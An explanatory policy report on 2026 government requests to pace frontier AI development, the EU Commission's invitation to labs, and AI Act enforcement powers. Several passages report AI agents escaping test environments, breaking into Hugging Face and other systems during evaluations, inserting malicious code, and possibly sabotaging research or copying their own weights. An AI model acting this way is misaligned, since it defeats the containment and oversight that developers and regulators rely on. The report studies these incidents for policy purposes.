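# Government requests to slow frontier AI releases, and how developers have answered

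## What a government can ask a developer to slow

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies are called developers or, more loosely, labs. In 2026 several governments began to discuss publicly how fast developers work. The President of the European Commission offered to help them slow down. The US government barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone. The British prime minister called for a global pact.

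Pacing, the term that caught on, means deliberately slowing the training, internal use or release of new models without stopping work altogether. A pause is a complete stop of some named activity, for a stated or open-ended time. Governments got the idea of pacing partly from people who work at the developers. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading developers asked the US government to prepare the means for a slowdown. In September, the Commission's president used a phrase from the title of an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published four days earlier.

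### The stages of a model's life

A delay has to fall somewhere in the making of a model, and where it falls decides what it prevents.

Work starts with pretraining, in which the model acquires its basic abilities by learning from very large amounts of data. This is the slowest and most expensive stage, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains in discussing a pretraining run that Anthropic postponed in November 2026. Delaying this stage has the widest effect because it postpones the model itself, so nobody inside or outside the company has the new abilities. Anthropic kept its smaller research experiments going, however, and Amodei expected them to make up for part of the delay.

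The next stage is reinforcement-learning training, in which the developer gives the model tasks and rewards it for completing them well. Slowing this stage delays skills such as carrying out long jobs without help, but leaves the pretrained model unchanged. It can also be a precaution against harm during training, since the model is already acting in practice environments that may be less sealed than their builders thought. Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk environments for several weeks in 2026, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

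A developer's own staff use a finished model before the public does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this period at weeks or months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it in 2023. Claude Mythos Preview is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. The interval may be shrinking. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its launch, although OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer.

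Employees can also do more with a model than customers can. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal versions that comply with any request, and internal systems that can read the company's private code and launch training runs. Developers increasingly use these systems for AI research, which is how internal use affects the speed of the whole field. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when a model helps build a more capable successor, which then does the same. Delaying internal use would interrupt that process, but delaying only the release would not.

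Developers often begin with a staged release, in which a few selected users get the model first and access widens later, before a general release opens it to the public. Postponing either one protects against misuse by customers, and if the model is good at hacking, the extra weeks give defenders time to repair their software. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small set of cybersecurity partners for similar reasons. Extra time for testing provides only limited certainty. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), current methods struggle to capture the hazards of frontier models in full, and a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release) cannot rule out unknown risks.

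A developer's staff can keep using a model while its release is delayed. If a government had persuaded OpenAI to hold GPT-4 back for another three months, OpenAI's staff would have worked with it for about nine months before release instead of six. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview even though the company did not plan to make it generally available. According to Delaney and colleagues, an employee may misuse or steal a model during this internal use, or the model may, without instruction, sabotage research or copy its own trained parameters out of the company. They add that developers may become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because release would help competitors. If so, developers would already want to keep such models internal when a government asked them to.

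### From public appeal to statute

The requests of 2026 differ in legal force as much as in the stage they affect. A public appeal has the least force because nobody has to answer it. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call on 30 November, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, but such an endorsement does not commit a company to any date.

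A government asks slightly more of developers when it invites them to talks, because it is asking them to attend. On 16 September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that she would invite the main frontier labs to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (Reuters, in Business Standard, *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks*, 2026). She gave no date for the meeting (Help Net Security, *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*, 2026).

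A government can also request information, either on a voluntary basis or under a law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let regulators request a developer's code, data and trained parameters. The bill has a practical weakness, according to Kwon and Casper, because officials would already have to know which company to investigate, and they would have no sign that a model used only internally exists. Disclosure does not itself delay a release, but a government can hardly ask a developer to hold back a model it does not know about.

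A request for voluntary pre-release testing starts to affect the release schedule, because the developer has to leave time for the tests. In the weeks before Anthropic launched its model Fable 5, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards.

In June 2026, the US government made a firmer request, asking OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. It is hard to judge how free OpenAI was to refuse. Stan describes a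 request that grew out of conversations with two government offices, whereas Fortune (2026) reported a month later that OpenAI "was forced" to delay the full rollout. Less than two weeks before its request to OpenAI, the government had also put pressure on another developer.

That earlier case was an order to withdraw. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which technology may go to foreigners, to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers, and access was restored after several weeks. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so unlike an ordinary release delay it restricted internal use, though only for foreign nationals. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*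 (2026), Anthropic objected that officials had given no specific details of their concern. It also said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

A statute binds every developer within its scope, so officials do not have to negotiate over each model. Those in force in the United States deal mostly with disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. Delaney and colleagues note that the act sets no minimum standard for the plan. A developer must also review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper find no definition of that word. None of these duties limits how fast a developer may proceed. Amodei has asked Congress for a law that would, but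 eleven weeks after his September essay, Ya Libnan's reprint reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

### How the matter became urgent

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, was the best-known early call for a slowdown. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors. If the labs did not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including industry executives. Mila, a large AI research institute in Quebec, reported in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* that its founder had signed.

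No major developer stopped. A year later, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), written on behalf of the organisers, said that the companies had, if anything, sped up. The organisers had quoted OpenAI's own statement that "at some point" the most advanced projects might need to limit the growth of the computing power they use, and replied that this point had come.

An accident three years later strengthened the argument. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI discovered only afterwards that models had access for months to what amounted to a shared message board during training. The attack happened during OpenAI's own testing, so a later release date would not have prevented it.

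The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, about a week after OpenAI's part in the attack became public. It had 1,134 signatories at publication (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 by the next day. They asked Washington to support joint work between countries on the technology and rules that would be needed to slow automated AI research on purpose. The US government's two interventions in June were over releases and hacking, but the employees were concerned with an earlier stage, the automation of research inside the companies.

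Frontier lab employees warned in an open letter that nobody could slow down if the need arose, because competitive pressure discourages each company and each country from slowing alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found the same view among the industry's leaders. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi warmly endorses the letter and argues that such a modest request was easier to sign than a call for a pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought the drafters had won broad support by understating the danger.

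Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. thezvi reproduces a count from the first evening, when 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and Google DeepMind. These shares are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Employees of xAI were notably absent.

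Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic said its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and that the world would need to pace AI progress if that progress became fast enough "at some point in the future". The organisers of the 2023 letter had already quoted nearly the same phrase back to OpenAI.

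### Weeks, months or a ceiling

There is no agreed way to measure pacing. TechRadar remarked in September 2026 that it could mean an extra week of safety testing or six months between major generations of models. It added that none of the companies behind Amodei's proposal had named a model that would arrive later because of it. The terms are also used inconsistently. Reuters reported von der Leyen's speech as support for "a pause in the development of the technology", although she had spoken of slowing down and of pacing.

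By the end of November, developers had adopted or proposed three different measures, all described in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Anthropic delayed its pretraining run by at least six weeks. Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest model to train the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people.

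There is no fixed way to convert one of these into another. A developer could follow a 90-day waiting period and still make a large jump in ability with every model, or stay below a capability limit and release something new each month. A delay of the same length also matters more when rivals are close behind. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because, he said, the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

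## The European Commission's invitation to the labs, September 2026

On 16 September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive body), offered to help frontier developers slow down. She made the offer in Strasbourg, in her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament. Amodei had called for slower progress in his essay four days earlier, and both Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had supported him, as Reuters reported in Business Standard.

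Two days before the speech, a Commission spokesman had been more reserved. He said that compliance with the law is an obligation, and that he knew of no contact from Anthropic about its proposal. His answer covered only what EU law already required of developers. Von der Leyen's offer concerned a slower pace, which the law did not require but some developers had said they wanted.

### Hacking and self-improving models

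Von der Leyen believed that Europe's prosperity and security would depend above all on how it handled AI and climate change. She called herself an optimist about AI. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary of the speech, includes her argument that Europe will not get the benefits of AI unless it deals with the risks.

Her main example was hacking. She said, "Models being developed will allow hacking on a level we never thought possible," and added that adversaries would soon have them. Help Net Security pointed out that the steps she announced to counter this danger were partnerships and a meeting.

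How much a slowdown would help depends on how an adversary gets such a model. If a hostile government buys access to an American model or steals one, a delay at the American company gives European defenders more time to repair their software. If that government trains its own model, the delay does not slow it down, and defenders may have to wait longer for the best tool for finding flaws in their own software.

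The other danger was what she called "self-recursive" models, meaning recursive self-improvement. She described AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, that had escaped the environments meant to contain them or inserted malicious code, and said these cases were only a glimpse of the risks to come (ABC Color, *Von der Leyen respalda ralentizar la IA de frontera*, 2026). She also said developers were "ringing the alarm" after the attack on Hugging Face (Eunews, *AI and climate*, 2026).

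Incidents like these are good evidence that developers can lose control of a model during testing. They are weaker evidence about self-improvement, since none of the cases von der Leyen cited involved a model building a more capable successor. For that part of her argument, she relied on the word of the chief executives of the most advanced companies. She said, without naming them, that they "tell us" it is "time to slow down on the self-recursive models".

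The meaning of "tell us" is unclear, because two days earlier her spokesman had known of no contact from Anthropic. Executives may have spoken to the Commission without his knowledge, or in the two days between. She may also have been referring to their public statements, in which case the Commission was backing a published proposal before discussing the terms with the company that made it.

Von der Leyen argued that because the developers themselves were clear about the danger, politicians should be too. Her argument has some force, because a company that earns money from better models has a reason to play down their dangers, so a warning from its chief executive deserves more weight than usual. But a company can believe its own warning and still propose a remedy that suits it. Cori Crider, who directs the Future of Tech Institute, was "not thrilled" to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost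 wholesale", according to *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*, a Tech Policy Press report (Soares and Jahangir, 2026). In the same report, Risto Uuk, head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, said von der Leyen had been "unusually direct" about the risks.

### What the offer contained

Von der Leyen promised to discuss with the labs how the EU could "support ongoing industry efforts", and the Commission's summary lists this among its initiatives in nearly the same words.

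The companies would explain what they were already doing, and the Commission would ask how it could help, whereas regulators usually set a requirement and wait for companies to meet it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*, similarly describes the purpose as a discussion of how public authorities can help the labs.

It is unclear whether the invitation extended beyond American companies. Soares and Jahangir write of leading American labs, while the Commission's own phrase, "main frontier labs", doesn't specify a nationality. A meeting of American companies could discuss the plans that Amodei, Altman and Musk had endorsed, but it could do little about the objection, raised that same week by US officials and some technology executives, that Chinese developers would carry on while the others waited.

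The "ongoing industry efforts" were also modest in mid-September, when no company behind Amodei's proposal had yet named a model it would delay. The Commission was offering to support a plan whose details the developers had not settled, so it could hardly have said which model would be delayed or for how long.

The summary gives no date for the Commission's meeting with the labs or for its work with other countries on testing models, though it does for much else. The Commission was to adopt its proposal on children's use of social media the next day. A framework for climate resilience was due in October, a set of industrial AI initiatives in November, and a law on job quality by the end of the year.

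The offer also carried no penalty for a developer that stayed away, or that came and then changed nothing. Von der Leyen was tougher elsewhere in the speech. The children's proposal would require platforms to prove that they are safe, shifting the burden of proof from the regulator to the company. A similar rule for frontier models would delay each release until the developer had shown that the model was safe. The Commission's list includes neither such a rule nor binding international rules, although several EU ministers called for a global pact in 2026.

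Uuk told Soares and Jahangir that the EU still needed "clear red lines", independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a stated plan for any system that nobody could show to be under meaningful human control. The last of these is the hardest for a policy based on support, because a developer might be confident in a model when outside evaluators are not.

Von der Leyen answered in part by pointing to Europe's existing law, the AI Act. She called it "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place" and said it put the EU in a position to shape global efforts. The Act allows the Commission to request information from developers and fine them, but she did not present the invitation as a use of those powers. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found her praise of guardrails ironic. He said the Commission had "teamed up with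 the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook", a reference to lobbying over the AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's AI rules.

The more practical part of the plan was work with other governments, and von der Leyen named Canada and the United Kingdom as partners for evaluating models, verification, early warning and AI security. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, was in the chamber at her invitation, and she proposed widening the EU's trade agreement with Canada into an alliance that would also cover AI and cybersecurity. An agreement to slow down would need much of this, because each company that promised to wait would want to know that the others were waiting too, and somebody would have to be able to check. In its summary, though, the Commission refers to *continuing* to work with partners, so at least some of this activity was already under way before anyone in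 Brussels talked about pacing.

These accounts, from 16 and 17 September, report a promise to hold a meeting. They do not cover whether the labs later attended or what they agreed to.

### Slowing the frontier while catching up

In the same speech, von der Leyen called for Europe to speed up. ABC Color reported that she wanted a massive increase in European computing power, which she linked to the EU's independence and national security. She said Europe needed its own AI capabilities and promised new ways of combining public and private money for start-ups, but gave no figures for the computing power or the funding.

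In July 2026 the Commission had already opened a call for tenders for up to seven AI gigafactories, backed by €10 billion of public funding, according to The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026). These are very large computing centres where European companies could train and run advanced models. The Commission was also pursuing a Cloud and AI Development Act. Margarida Silva of the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations told Soares and Jahangir that the act is meant to triple computing capacity within the EU.

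In late August, three weeks before she backed pacing, von der Leyen told a gathering of French employers that AI was "an economic and technological battle" and that "we now need to scale up".

Von der Leyen had changed her view of the kind of success Europe needed. In her 2025 address she had said that "a European AI is essential for our future independence", according to Science|Business' *Europe’s independence hinges on innovation, von der Leyen says*. In 2026 she said that Europeans "do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to gain the most from it. Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift. She compared AI to the printing press, which a German invented and all of western Europe learned to use. The initiatives promised for November likewise concern the use of AI, in health, transport, food and farming, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space.

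On this view, Europe would lose little by supporting slower frontier AI development. A hospital that has barely begun to use current models for cancer screening does not urgently need the next one. Europe would lose more if developers postponed releases, because European companies would then wait longer for the tools they are supposed to profit from. It would lose less if developers kept to their release dates and slowed only the use of new models in their own research, at least until the slower research began to delay later models.

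Pacing could even help Europe catch up. If a limit applied only to the most capable models, a European developer could keep working on weaker ones while the leaders waited. American opponents of a slowdown could fairly complain that the EU was encouraging US companies to wait while it paid for their competitors' computers. The two aims would conflict if the policy worked and a European developer reached the frontier, because that developer would face the same delays as everyone else just after public money had helped it get there.

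Europe also has a reason to want its own models that has little to do with speed. The National reports that the US order against Anthropic in June had particularly alarmed European governments because it cut foreigners off from models they might come to depend on. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned of a "kill switch", meaning that whoever controls the leading models or their infrastructure could cut Europe off to coerce it. Slowing the frontier would not remove that risk, because Washington could still withdraw an American model released six months late.

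Some of von der Leyen's critics doubt that the EU is catching up at all. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Soares and Jahangir that the EU talked about digital sovereignty more seriously than before but had not managed to reduce its dependencies. Crider thought the EU knew it needed its own infrastructure but acted as if it could advance only through the large American technology companies. If they are right, the conflict between pacing and catching up is mostly theoretical for now, and the more pressing problem is that Europe has little influence over the companies it depends on.

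### Whether Europe can slow a model built elsewhere

The day after the speech, Euronews published *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Eunews had already summed up the speech's theme as learning to manage what Europe can no longer stop. Sceptics argue that the companies von der Leyen wanted to slow down are mostly American, and that the EU has no authority to postpone a training run in the United States.

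The usual reply is that these companies want to sell in Europe. The European Commission's review of its second year in office describes a single market of 450 million people. Companies that sell there must follow EU rules, and few would lightly give up so many customers. Von der Leyen made a similar argument about trade with China in the same speech. She said China "also needs our European market" and promised to use "all the tools at our disposal" to rebalance the relationship, but she offered the AI developers support (von der Leyen's *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026)).

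The EU's greatest influence over release comes from controlling access to its market. If it kept a new model off that market for three months, the developer could still launch everywhere else on the original date, and only Europeans would wait. The developer would delay the worldwide launch only if it preferred a single release date, or expected to lose more by annoying European regulators than it would gain by launching earlier in other countries. The large size of the European market makes both more likely.

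Market access has much less effect on what happens inside a company, where staff could keep using a model for research on its successor even if it had no European customers. This is a serious limit because the slowdown von der Leyen endorsed was about self-improving models. The EU could in principle make market access depend on how a company behaves during training, but it would then need to know what was happening inside laboratories on another continent and be willing to refuse a model if it found that behavior unsatisfactory.

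A European ban on an American model would harm users in Europe in much the same way that Barrot feared an American ban would. Between 70 and 80 per cent of Europeans use American AI models, according to The National, and von der Leyen said that European businesses were adopting AI at a similar pace to their American competitors.

Europe also could not quickly replace what it had refused. The National expected five large American technology companies to invest $450 billion in AI in 2026, roughly 40 times the public money behind the gigafactories, which is about $11.65 billion. The two sums are not strictly comparable, since one is a year's corporate investment and the other is public support for a building programme, but the gap is wide enough that this hardly matters.

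A confrontation would probably also draw in the US government. Donald Trump had dismissed the alarm about AI safety, and Reuters noted that the speech put von der Leyen at odds with him. A developer that did not want to slow down could ask Washington to defend it, though others might welcome a European request as a justification for slowing down.

The sceptics are therefore largely right about training and internal use. They are less right about release, because the EU could impose a delay on its own territory and might sometimes cause a longer one elsewhere. By offering support, the Commission avoids the problem of authority, since it is asking developers only for what some of them say they want. But the offer gives it no way to compel a company that loses interest.

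The Commission would also need something useful to offer, possibly independent testing, which the developers cannot credibly provide for themselves. Nicole Lemke, an AI policy researcher at the think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that the invitation signals an ambition to govern frontier AI risks. She warned that expertise at the frontier builds on itself, including the ability to evaluate models. In her view, Europe did not have to win the race to build the largest systems, but it needed "enough technical depth in models and hardware" to keep its advantages in applying AI. The same depth would help European officials judge whether a developer's account of its own slowdown was true.

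## What the EU AI Act lets the Commission do about a release

Unlike von der Leyen's invitation, the AI Act binds any developer that wants to sell in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and request that they take a model off the market. But the Act does not limit the pace of releases or require developers to get the Commission's approval before a release. Officials would have to justify a delay by the risks of the particular model or by the developer's failure to follow the rules.

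### From the training plan to the launch

A hypothetical American developer with a turnover of €20 billion plans to train a new model using 5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations) and sell it in Europe. Article 51 of the Act, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer's model would exceed that threshold, so it would be presumed to be a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers have extra duties.

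The new model will pass the threshold a fifth of the way through its training. Computing power is only a rough guide to ability, so the Commission can also designate a model that was trained with less but matches the most advanced ones. The Commission has been reviewing the threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the threshold, or after learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes that developers allocate computing power well in advance. This developer knew from its own plan that the model would pass the threshold, so its two weeks probably began before training did. If they began only when the model passed the threshold, on day 20 of a 100-day training run at a steady rate, the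 developer would have until day 34.

Officials learn of a model through early notice only if its developer plans to release it in Europe. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the duty to notify as covering models "to be placed on the EU market", so a developer that meant to keep a model for its own researchers could argue that it did not have to give notice.

The developer may argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, not from the date of the rejection.

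Article 55 lists these four duties. The developer must test the model by recognised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules), and protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and misuse. A developer that started this work late might have to postpone its launch. But the Act sets no minimum period for testing, and the developer decides when it has done enough.

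The AI Office originally offered to work closely, from August 2025, with developers that followed its code of practice so that their models could reach the European market "without delay".

### From questions to withdrawal

Suppose a model is two months from launch and European Commission officials doubt the developer's claim that it cannot help criminals break into hospital networks. They would probably start by talking to the company. The Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

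The Commission's first formal power is to request documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Its request must include a legal basis, a purpose, a deadline and a warning about the fines for misleading answers (the European Commission's *Article 91*). In the hospital case, officials could ask for the results of the hacking tests and a description of the safeguards.

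If the documents were insufficient, the AI Office could evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission has also been building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cited the German technology site Heise. Without them, it would depend heavily on the developer's account of what the model can do.

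The Commission's powers that bear directly on a release are in Article 93 of the Act. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission may request measures to reduce it. It may also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article doesn't apply the test of serious concern to these stronger requests. It requires only that they be "necessary and appropriate", although a court would probably want comparable evidence before upholding one.

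A restriction could in principle delay a launch, for example by limiting access to a few security firms until the developer had fixed the model's safeguards. It would work best before general release, especially for an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run the parameters and a recall can't retrieve those copies.

A developer could avoid a confrontation by offering commitments to reduce a systemic risk. Article 93 lets the Commission make these commitments legally binding and then close the case. A promise to wait three months before a general release might qualify if the developer used the time to fix a specific danger. A promise to slow down in general would fit less well, because it would not address an identified risk in a particular model.

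A developer that refuses one of these demands risks a fine. *Article 101* of the Act sets the maximum at 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The imaginary developer, with a turnover of €20 billion, could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

A fine of €600 million equals about eleven days of this developer's sales. If it expected a three-month delay to cost more, it might be tempted to launch anyway and pay the fine. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that Brussels can also cut a company off from the European market. Article 93 does this less directly, by having the Commission request that the developer withdraw its model, and Article 101 punishes a refusal with a fine.

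Any fine would also come well after the launch. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The prospect of a long case might still make a company careful, as might the €890 million fine the Commission imposed on Google in July 2026 under a different digital law.

### What the Code of Practice adds

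The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or what level of risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document written by independent experts and published in July 2025, goes into more detail. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A signatory agrees to write a report on each such model before placing it on the market. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office should have it by the day of release, but the company may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later. Officials may therefore receive the full report after customers have started using the model.

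The chapter is stricter when the risk is too high. Each signatory defines in advance how much risk it will accept and commits to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it stays within that limit. Otherwise the signatory must strengthen the safeguards and assess the risk again, and if necessary hold the model back or withdraw it. This is the closest the EU's rules come to a duty to pause. Its weakness is that the company both sets the limit and judges whether the model has exceeded it.

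Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Musk's xAI, which Soares lists as X, signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta did not sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

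Meta is still bound by the Act despite refusing to sign the Code. Under *Article 55*, a developer outside the Code has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties. But that developer has not made the Code's promise to stop when a risk is unacceptable. xAI's partial signature is useful to a government interested in pacing because the chapter it accepted is the one that deals with holding a model back.

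### Before a model reaches the market

Much of the slowdown that von der Leyen endorsed would take place inside the companies, where the Act is weakest. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the Act's rules for general-purpose models exclude models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market.

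The exclusion seems to conflict with Article 55, which requires a developer to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use (*Article 55*). One possible reading is that a developer planning a European launch must deal with dangers arising during training, but the Commission can enforce that duty only once the model is on the market. On that reading, officials could later penalise the imaginary developer for careless training but could not have stopped the training run.

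The Act is less clear about internal use. A company that builds its own model into its own software only for internal work has not normally placed the model on the market, provided the work is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. If a developer's engineers in Dublin used such a model to write code, they might bring it under the Act before it had any customers. The Commission would find that much harder to argue about engineers in San Francisco, because the Act concerns the Union market. A developer could therefore keep its most sensitive research in the United States and launch in Europe months later.

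The hacking incidents of summer 2026 also raised the question of whether the Act applies to models still under test, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems during evaluations. Some lawyers think it does not. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during the test itself, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* supports the Commission's position by noting that the research exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions. An agent that escapes onto the open internet is arguably in such conditions, though nobody planned to test it there.

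No court has ruled on the Commission's argument. Even if it is correct, it would let officials act only after an escape, and perhaps demand better containment for the next test. It would give them no say over a training run in which nothing had gone wrong.

The AI Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, left the systemic-risk duties unchanged, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. It gave frontier developers no extra time to comply and the Commission no new power to delay a launch. It did postpone the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028 (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)).

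### The information requests so far

The Commission was already in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic when its powers took effect. On 31 July, officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents before the public knew, and that the Commission might follow up more formally (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). AP reported the same day that the AI Office was taking on 38 more people to monitor AI companies.

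The Commission sent its first formal requests in August. On 1 September it confirmed that it had written to more than thirty companies about copyright and the safety and security of their models, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. It did not name the companies. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, told the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the recipients (dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)).

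Reports differ on when the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say they were sent in October. Virkkunen told journalists during Web Summit in Lisbon that the questions had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*).

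Her date is more reliable because she runs the policy and spoke on the record. She also distinguished these questions from an earlier request about the companies' safety measures, their use of outside testers and their monitoring of models already on sale. The mid-October press reports describe a request on similar subjects, so they probably concern the earlier round, since she had only just named the companies that received it. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* also reports two requests to each company. There may still have been a separate October letter, because Punto Informatico links the requests to advice from the Commission's scientific experts, who met on 9 October.

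The November questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The effects in the EU matter legally because the Commission's case for applying the Act to an escaped test model depends on them.

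Virkkunen said she was asking because the Commission still lacked an overall picture of incidents. Companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She said companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. Because a developer cannot report what it has not noticed, a legal duty to report is of limited use in such cases.

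The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. Bloomberg then reported that the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though it could delay the decision until January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That reading of the Act is broader than that of the official who said the rules do not apply during testing. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

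Formal proceedings would not by themselves stop a launch, because Articles 91 to 93 do not oblige a developer to hold back a model during an investigation. Both companies could keep releasing models unless the Commission separately asked them not to. Several campaign groups want it to be ready to do so. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to back the requests with the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market, and to make the EU able to check developers' claims about computing power and test results itself. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organise an earlier appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years".

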